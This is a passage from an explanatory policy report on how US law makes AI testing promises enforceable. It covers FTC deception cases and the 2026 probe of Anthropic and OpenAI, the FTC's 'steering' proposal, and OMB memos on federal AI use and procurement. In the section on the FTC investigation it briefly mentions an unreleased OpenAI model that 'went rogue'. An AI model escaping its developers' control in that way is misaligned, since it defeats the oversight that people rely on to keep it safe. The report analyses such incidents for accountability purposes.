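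The argument about speed has some merit. The accord took about a week to go from a dinner conversation to six signatures, whereas the Commerce Department needed more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule under the 2023 order. Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI legislation. A detailed testing rule could become outdated in the same way. Companies also sometimes act without a legal duty, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord.

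But none of this is a reason to keep the auditors' findings inside the companies. A company can choose its own testing methods and still publish the results, with dangerous details removed. The 2023 commitments were also voluntary, and they included public reports. Supporters of self-regulation have a reason to want publication too, because they can't show that self-regulation works without it.

Some pressure for binding rules now comes from within the industry. In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a policy paper from December 2026, Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. The accord's six signatories have not ruled out legislation either, and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

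## Can a company be penalised for breaking a voluntary promise?

A company can be penalised in some cases. The AI companies' pledges to the White House set no penalties, but a company that makes false public statements about its testing may violate section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces section 5. Cases are usually about the false statement, because skipping a test is not in itself deceptive.

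### When a broken promise is deceptive

The legal test comes from a policy statement that the Commission issued in 1983. As Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, it covers implied claims and half-truths as well as outright lies. The Commission has to show three things:

1. The company made a representation, or left out something important.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
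3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

The company's motive doesn't matter. The Commission also doesn't have to find a customer who was actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. A company must have evidence for a factual claim at the time it makes the claim, so advertising 99% accuracy without measuring it breaks this rule even if the figure turns out to be right.

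Section 5 can apply to voluntary promises. American companies could once join Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. The Commission brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to it or to its predecessor.

A pledge to the president is a slightly harder case, because a company could argue that it was addressing the government and that no customer relied on the pledge. That argument would be weak if the company repeated the pledge on its website or in sales material.

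#### Two hypothetical companies

Suppose a developer sells a model to hospitals and states on its website that an outside auditor tested it for leaks of patient data, when no auditor did. This is an express claim of fact that a hospital cannot easily check, and it is material because it concerns the safety of patients' records. The Commission would have a strong case, and still a good one if an auditor had read the developer's procedures but never tested the model.

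The Commission can also take action against auditors. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to make. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

A developer that promises only to "work towards" independent testing is making a claim about its intentions and efforts, and a few serious meetings with auditors might be enough to make that claim true. The Commission would have to show that the developer never meant to work towards testing, or had done nothing while it kept advertising the promise. Dropping the plan and saying so would probably be lawful. The same promise would be much riskier under the heading "Independently tested", because the Commission looks at the overall impression the text gives.

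The same distinction applies to the September 2026 accord, which makes hiring an auditor a commitment but the board meeting only a goal. It would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it missed the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor and admitted it, but easy if it announced an auditor it had not hired.

This gives developers an incentive to publish less about safety, because a detailed safety report contains many claims that the Commission can check.

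#### When failing to test is unfair

The ban on unfair practices can apply to a company that made no promise. The Commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

In December 2023 the Commission used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that false matches had led staff to follow, search and accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The case shows that failing to test can be part of a violation, but the Commission relied on injuries to shoppers. Such a case would be harder to bring over an untested model that had not hurt anyone.

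### What a violation costs

The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It normally gets an order, often by settlement, that forbids the company to repeat the conduct. A company that breaks the order can then face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate. Facebook, for example, paid no fine when it settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

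A company can, however, be penalised for a first violation if it knowingly breaks a specific FTC regulation, or if it engages in a practice it knows the Commission has already found unlawful in a contested case against someone else.

Refunds became harder to get in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender. Lower courts had ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion under section 13(b) of the Act. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows courts to issue injunctions but not to order repayment. The Commission can still seek refunds through a slower route, by first winning an administrative order and then persuading a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies may also agree to pay in a settlement.

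Private citizens can't sue under section 5. State consumer-protection laws often allow penalties for a first violation, so state officials are a more immediate threat in some cases. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

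### Cases about AI accuracy and testing

The Commission has brought several cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do:

| Company | Claim | The Commission's allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition was among the most accurate on the market and had no gender or racial bias | It lacked evidence for either claim | Final order in January 2025, no payment |
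| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | It had not tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | Final order in early 2025, $193,000 |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% accuracy on general text | Final order in August 2025, no payment |

IntelliVision had also claimed to train its software on millions of faces. The Commission alleged that the company used pictures of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of them with software. Its complaint cited NIST's public tests, in which IntelliVision's algorithms did not rank among the top hundred. A poor NIST score can therefore become evidence against a company that advertises better performance. The order requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing to support any claim about accuracy or bias.

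Workado's error was to market its detector for all kinds of text when, according to the Commission, the model behind it worked well only on academic writing. The detector was 53% accurate, about the same as a coin toss. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without evidence and tell customers about the settlement.

All three companies settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. The sums were small. For a large developer, the main burden of a similar settlement would be the order, which typically lasts 20 years and exposes the developer to fines for later false claims.

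The FTC can set aside an order before it expires, though. In 2024 the Commission accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of providing a tool that produced detailed fake customer reviews from very little input. The vote was 3–2, with Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissenting. The final order that December barred Rytr from selling a service for writing reviews. A year later, after the AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that burdened AI innovation, the Commission reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unjustifiably held back innovation.

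The Rytr case shows that enforcement depends on who runs the Commission, but not that the Commission has given up on false claims about AI. The Commission had charged that customers might misuse Rytr's tool, not that Rytr had lied about it, and the order against Workado became final under the same chairman.

### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident can't have prompted it. The Act largely exempts non-profits from section 5, so METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a defendant.

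The Commission sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) dates the investigation to the summer. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. According to Curi's unnamed source, the Commission asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials best fits a deception case, since officials could compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records.

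OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the FTC said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. More organisations are due to receive demands for information.

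That is the latest publicly known step. The Commission can demand evidence without accusing a company of anything, and it may close the investigation without bringing a case. But an investigation can burden a company even if no case follows. Anthropic, which was pitching its share sale to investors the same day, said the investigation could lead to significant expense and changes to how its models are designed.

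### Is undisclosed "steering" deceptive?

In July 2026 the Commission proposed a much broader use of section 5, voting 2–0 to seek public comment (FTC, 2026). Its earlier AI cases were mostly about claims that companies made for their products, while the new theory covers the products' own output to people. A December 2025 executive order required the Commission to write the proposal.

The Commission argues that AI companies promise users, openly or by implication, the most accurate answer the technology allows. It concludes that a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal, such as an ideology or "equity", has probably misled its customers. It cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. The Commission also argues that a state law requiring such steering would not excuse the company, and that federal law probably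 overrides such state laws.

Companies could avoid liability through a prominent disclosure to users, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Ordinary mistakes, often called hallucinations, would not count as deception, nor would blocking illegal content or cyberattacks. However, Spencer Fane notes that overstating a model's accuracy could still be deceptive. A case on those grounds would be conventional and similar to the one against Workado.

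#### The free-speech objection

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a chatbot has no neutral, unsteered version to return to. Developers have to train a raw model further before it is useful, and that training involves choices about what a good answer is. The groups compare those choices to editing, which the First Amendment protects. They write that nobody would call it consumer protection if the government told newspapers that promised accuracy to drop their editorial slant or print a disclaimer.

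They also object that the Commission is taking sides, because its examples of distortion include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices". A later Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science.

Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites an awkward precedent from 2004, when the Commission declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself. The article also criticises the proposal for identifying no false advertisement or deceived customer.

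The Commission's concern has some merit. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national-security think tank, points out that people now use AI for financial, legal and medical questions. A company that advertised its medical chatbot as neutral while secretly favouring a sponsor's drugs would be deceiving patients on any ordinary view. But to establish that, officials need only identify a specific claim and show that it was false. The general theory requires them to decide what the most accurate answer to a political question would be, and the free-speech objection to that is strong.

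The objection is much weaker against false claims about testing. Officials don't have to judge a model's output to find out whether an auditor tested the model, and the three groups accept that the Commission may police marketing and security claims.

The proposal could, however, make some testing promises harder to keep. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to look for bias and discrimination. If a developer found that its hiring model underrated women and retrained it, that might count as steering, even though the change would make the model more accurate if the old scores were wrong. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the Commission wrongly assumes that removing bias reduces accuracy. A cautious developer might disclose its changes or not look for bias at all.

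On 31 August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would be guidance, and the law firm BCLP's article *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance.

### False statements to investors

Securities law applies when a company misleads people who buy or sell its shares or other securities. The false statement must be material to investors, and under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the company must have made it knowingly or recklessly. The law covers private companies raising money as well as listed ones. A start-up that falsely told investors an independent laboratory had tested its model could face a fraud case even if it had no customers yet.

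The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces federal securities laws, can seek fines for a first violation. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A vague aim to "work towards" testing would again be hard to challenge in court, unless the company had already abandoned that aim.

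## What must federal agencies test and disclose about the AI they use?

Federal agencies must test AI before relying on it for serious decisions about people, keep checking it afterwards, and publish a list of their AI uses every year. Most of these duties come from OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo dropped an earlier duty to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

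### From the 2020 order to the current memo

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, set out principles for AI in government, such as accuracy, reliability and security. Section 5 required agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Congress wrote the inventories into law in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, so a president can't end them by revoking the order.

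Neither the order nor the act set out a detailed testing procedure. OMB supplied one in March 2024 with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the memo known as M-24-10. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures. The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 but kept much of its structure.

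M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The White House list of OMB memos up to 24 June 2026 has no title suggesting that it was amended or replaced, and an inspector general was still criticizing an agency's high-impact classifications in September.

The memo applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators, but its testing rules exempt the intelligence agencies. The memo does not cover national security systems, which include weapons.

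### Which uses count as high-impact

The testing rules cover only high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on privacy, health, infrastructure, and access to jobs, credit or housing. Software that picks out benefit claims to deny would normally qualify, unlike software that drafts press releases.

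OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and federal hiring. An agency can rebut the presumption by sending written reasons to its chief AI officer, the official who promotes and oversees the agency's use of AI. A use can still be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

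The presumption that listed uses are high-impact has limited force because it applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is usually the point in dispute. In the 2025 inventories, agencies reported 110 uses that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that they had decided were not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, many agencies cited the "principal basis" criterion as the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover tools with very little influence on decisions.

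Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that "principal basis" replaced "control or significantly influence" under the Trump administration. But M-24-10 already used "principal basis" in its definitions, and used the broader wording for the categories of AI use it presumed to meet them. The Trump administration therefore narrowed the presumption more than the definition.

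The policy leaves room for interpretation in hiring. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That seems right if a recruiter reads every application and treats the AI's score as one factor among several. But if 2,000 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 50 applications that the software ranks highest, the software has effectively rejected the rest.

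### The seven practices, applied to a colonoscopy tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI to help review colonoscopy results, and its inventory classes this as high-impact. Such a tool might miss a growth that later becomes cancer, or flag healthy tissue and lead to a needless procedure. M-25-21 requires the VA to follow seven practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The VA must test the tool and plan how to reduce its risks. The tests should reflect expected results in real use, so images from the VA's own patients would be better evidence than a vendor's demonstration. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the VA must test the product from outside, for instance by giving it images and checking its answers.
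2. **Impact assessment.** The VA documents the tool's purpose, benefits, costs, data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and sets dates for reassessment. Someone at the VA who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.
3. **Monitoring.** Staff must look for problems after deployment. A tool that worked well could start making mistakes if a hospital bought new cameras.
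4. **Training.** Doctors need to know how to interpret the tool's output, including what it tends to miss.
5. **Human oversight.** The level of oversight must suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. Here, a doctor could examine the images without the software.
6. **Remedies and appeals.** People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". This suits a refused benefit better than a missed growth, for which a second medical opinion would be more useful.
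7. **Public feedback.** Doctors and the public must have a way to comment on the tool, where appropriate.

The memo sets no pass mark for any of this and doesn't require red-teaming, although it names hostile manipulation of AI as a source of risk. M-24-10 mentioned red-teaming only in a recommendation that agencies ask sellers of generative AI for test results.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the VA had completed all nine risk-management fields in its inventory for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including the colonoscopy tool. Most of these fields are multiple-choice, so a patient can look up whether the VA says it tested the tool but not how many growths the tool missed. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2024 entries contained more information about how it managed risks to veterans. The VA may be taking the same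 care as before while disclosing less about it.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". M-24-10 had a similar rule with a deadline of 1 December 2024, but it let OMB grant extensions of up to a year. OMB granted them for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21 has no extensions, but it gives agencies two ways to keep a use that skips some of the practices.

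A chief AI officer can waive individual practices for a specific system after finding in writing that following them would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified, and the agency must publish a summary. Some agencies have set stricter conditions. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

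A pilot of limited scale and duration is also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum length or number of users. This exemption could cover many federal AI uses, since Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed.

Waivers seem to be rare. In April 2026 FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention any, and it identified only one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The department's chief AI officer had waived independent review of a tool that draws lessons from document searches. The tool didn't need a waiver, though, because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

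One likely reason is that reclassifying a use is easier. A finding that the use isn't high-impact exempts it from all seven practices at once, whereas a waiver covers only the practices it names, and the officer has to renew it every year.

### What changed between the two memos

M-24-10 had two overlapping categories, safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, with extra duties for the second. M-25-21 merged them. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents M-25-21 as a way to avoid "new layers of approvals", and calls chief AI officers "change agents and AI advocates". These officers also decide on waivers, so an agency's main promoter of AI can waive a required test.

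| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in real-world conditions; don't use the AI unless results show benefits and adequate control of risks | Test before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Cover purpose, risks and data; don't use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Cover purpose, data, effects and costs; an official signs to accept the risk |
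| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Tests and periodic human review, where feasible |
| Training | Periodic and specific to the system | Much the same |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not make without extra human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use |
| Discrimination | Test for significant differences between groups; reduce harmful ones or stop | Describe plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor for civil rights violations |
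| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Public feedback | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to comment, where appropriate |
| Notice that AI is in use | Tell people who use an AI-based service and are likely to feel its effects | No equivalent practice |
| Notice of a harmful decision | Tell the person when AI results in a decision against them | No equivalent practice |
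| Choice of a human alternative | Offer one for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, "when possible" |

The new memo's testing and training requirements are similar to the old ones, but the rules on telling people about AI changed much more. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the memo had kept a significant number of the old practices. An earlier Brookings analysis, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, also found the guidance similar.

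#### Notice and the option to refuse AI

Under M-24-10, an agency had to notify a person when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refused benefit or a finding that a transaction was fraudulent. The notice had to explain how to contact the agency and, where relevant, how to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice in some cases, such as during an active criminal investigation.

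M-25-21 keeps the appeal but drops the notice that AI was involved, which makes the appeal less useful. Someone who loses a benefit will normally still be told, but if the letter doesn't mention software, they may argue about their income when the software actually confused them with someone else. Other laws can require an agency to give reasons for a decision, but the memo does not require those reasons to mention AI.

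M-24-10 also required agencies to give people a convenient way to choose a human alternative, with exceptions for fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigations. A chief AI officer could waive this requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.

Dropping this option is defensible, since running two versions of a service costs money and the human version may be slower. Omitting notice is harder to defend, because an agency that already sends a refusal letter could add a sentence about AI at little cost.

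Probably few people had used these protections before they ended. Both duties took effect on 1 December 2024 and ended about four months later, when OMB replaced the memo. Agencies may never have had to meet them for AI uses that had extensions.

### What the public inventories show

For the 2025 round, agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out what an entry must include, mainly the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits and outputs, its stage of development, whether it is high-impact and whether a vendor supplied it. Depending on the use, the agency also describes the data, links to a privacy assessment and lists any demographic variables the model uses.

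The nine extra fields apply only to deployed high-impact uses. In them, an agency must state whether it has tested the AI, completed an impact assessment and had the use independently reviewed. It must also report on monitoring, training, fail-safes, appeals and feedback, and describe the AI's possible effects. It doesn't have to publish the test results.

Several kinds of AI don't need an individual entry:

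- AI in national security systems or the intelligence agencies
- most basic and applied research, unless it aims to build a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about people
- 20 common commercial uses, such as drafting documents, writing code and unlocking a phone by face recognition, which agencies report together

The Defense Department is exempt from the whole inventory. A common commercial use of AI still needs its own entry if it is high-impact. Agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they may not withhold entries to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

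#### The 2025 totals

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates a 105% rise from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings puts the increase at 69%. Brookings probably used a higher total for 2024, since a 69% rise implies a starting total of about 2,140, and several agencies, including the departments of Transportation and Education, were missing from the first 2024 count.

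Some of the growth is only better reporting. The number of uses NASA reported rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. A spokesperson told FedScoop that there had been no major change in how much AI the agency used.

In 2025, agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, they had classed 351 (16.5%) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The share fell partly because almost none of NASA's entries were high-impact. Without them, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

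Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those in the old categories, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which sort threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies again justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That is debatable for a tool that sorts threats, because an agent makes the decision but may consider only the reports that the software ranks highest. Eight uses were labeled high-impact for the first time.

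### How well agencies have complied

Agencies were slow to follow the earlier rules too. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in Executive Order 13960 and two related measures. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. It told 15 agencies to correct their AI inventories.

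Agencies were due to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by 30 September 2025. FedScoop found about 20 of these plans.

The more important test was the deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about it later that month, and also checked their inventories:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
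| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
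| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No updated inventory and no reply |

Reclassifying a use isn't necessarily evasion. The two Energy Department uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant for office work that would rarely be the principal basis for a serious decision.

Homeland Security's silence is more worrying because its high-impact AI tools include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identities against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since people had known the deadline was coming.

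Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the required information on risks. This is the closest available measure of unfinished work, but it doesn't show how many uses went untested, because an agency may have run a test and left the field blank. An entry with one blank also counts the same as an entry with nine. The figure dates from around the deadline, and some agencies have filled gaps since.

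*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally by AI Analytics, finds that about seven in ten agencies report nothing about any given safeguard. That figure probably overstates the problem, because agencies with no deployed high-impact uses don't have to fill in the safeguard fields.

Audits can reveal more than an inventory because auditors can ask for documents. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required large agencies to convene such a board by early July 2025. The SBA had reported no high-impact uses that April, although it backs loans to small businesses and AI for loan decisions is in a category presumed to be high-impact. The SBA's April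 report could be accurate if its staff make those decisions without AI.

### Who can enforce the memo

OMB can ask an agency for proof that it follows the practices, in a periodic review or at any other time. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline, and the agency that wants to use a non-compliant system is also the one that must switch it off. Otherwise, enforcement depends on pressure from the president and OMB. Inspectors general and GAO can expose a failure and recommend changes, but they can't order an agency to stop using a system. Congress can hold hearings or cut funding.

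Citizens generally can't sue to enforce OMB memos, including this one. Suppose the VA refused a veteran's benefit after untested software wrongly flagged the claim as fraudulent. The veteran could still appeal the refusal under veterans' law, or argue that the VA had violated their constitutional right to a fair process. The lack of testing might then help show that the decision was unreliable.

The inventories have a firmer legal basis because a statute requires them. Someone could sue to make an agency publish one, but would first have to show how its absence had harmed them.

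Anyone who challenges a decision also needs evidence of what the AI did. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An AI output may become a record if the agency relies on it in a decision. Even then, the agency may be allowed to destroy some records once it no longer needs them, possibly before the person affected learns that AI was involved.

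## How do government contracts turn testing policy into a duty?

The White House usually can't command AI companies, but it can tell agencies to sign contracts only with those that agree to testing. OMB has done this in two memos: M-25-22, on buying AI in general, and M-26-04, on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, has since written its own standard clause for LLMs.

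### From memo to invoice

Suppose the Social Security Administration wants software that sorts disability claims. The agency puts OMB's terms into its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, and the winning company accepts them by signing the contract. If the agency later ends the contract because the company refused a promised test, the termination stays on the company's record, which other agencies check before awarding work.

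The agency is the weak point in this arrangement, because a company owes only what its contract requires. If an official forgets to include a term, the company usually doesn't have to meet it. Under a doctrine dating from 1963, courts can read some missing clauses into a contract, but only clauses that a statute or regulation requires, and an OMB memo is neither.

A company risks more by lying about a skipped test than by admitting it. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim at 2025 rates. Suppose the company bills $1 million in twelve monthly invoices, each falsely certifying that it ran the required tests. If a court found the untested software worthless, the company could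 owe $3 million in damages and up to about $340,000 in penalties. If it had admitted missing the tests, it would normally face only the remedies in the contract.

Employees can also sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend entirely on the agency that bought the software, which may be reluctant to admit a bad purchase.

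### What M-25-22 requires buyers to test

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency extends after that date. It came out on the same day as M-25-21, the memo on agencies' own use of AI.

Before choosing a vendor, an agency must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". For the disability software, it could give every bidder's product the same few hundred old claims and compare the results with the decisions of experienced staff. If the agency expects a high-impact use, it must also tell bidders so when practicable, and say what documentation they will have to provide.

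The contract must let the agency keep testing, for example every three or six months. In its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real cases, and the vendor should not have access to them. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must supervise closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to verify or repeat the results. The contract can't stop officials from sharing the vendor's methods and results internally, but nobody has to publish them.

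The terms on performance are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require vendors to monitor their systems, fix unacceptable behaviour, and go back to an earlier version if a new one falls below the agreed standard. This leaves a sizeable gap because vendors often update AI products. The memo also sets no pass mark and doesn't require red-teaming.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells agency heads to buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

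- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

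The exception at the end makes the neutrality requirement partly a disclosure rule. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments by, for instance, sharing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

OMB had until 20 November 2025 to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, is dated 11 December, three weeks after the deadline. Every LLM solicitation since then must include terms on the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

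Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- an acceptable-use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to complain about outputs that break the principles

Large developers already publish most of this, so the minimum adds little work for them. An agency can also ask for system prompts, content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can ask whether the vendor uses red-teaming to look for biased answers. Neither memo suggests asking vendors for any other information on red-teaming, including tests for hacking or weapons risks.

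Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair to M-26-04, though M-25-22 calls for agencies to run their own tests. The second may matter less over time, because agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. Many federal contracts run for a year at a time with such options, so the new terms should reach many of them fairly soon.

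#### The word "material"

OMB also advises agencies to label the relevant documentation requirements "material to eligibility and payment". The law firm Baker Botts warns that this phrase could trigger False Claims Act liability for every non-compliant invoice. OMB gives the narrower purpose of helping agencies end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

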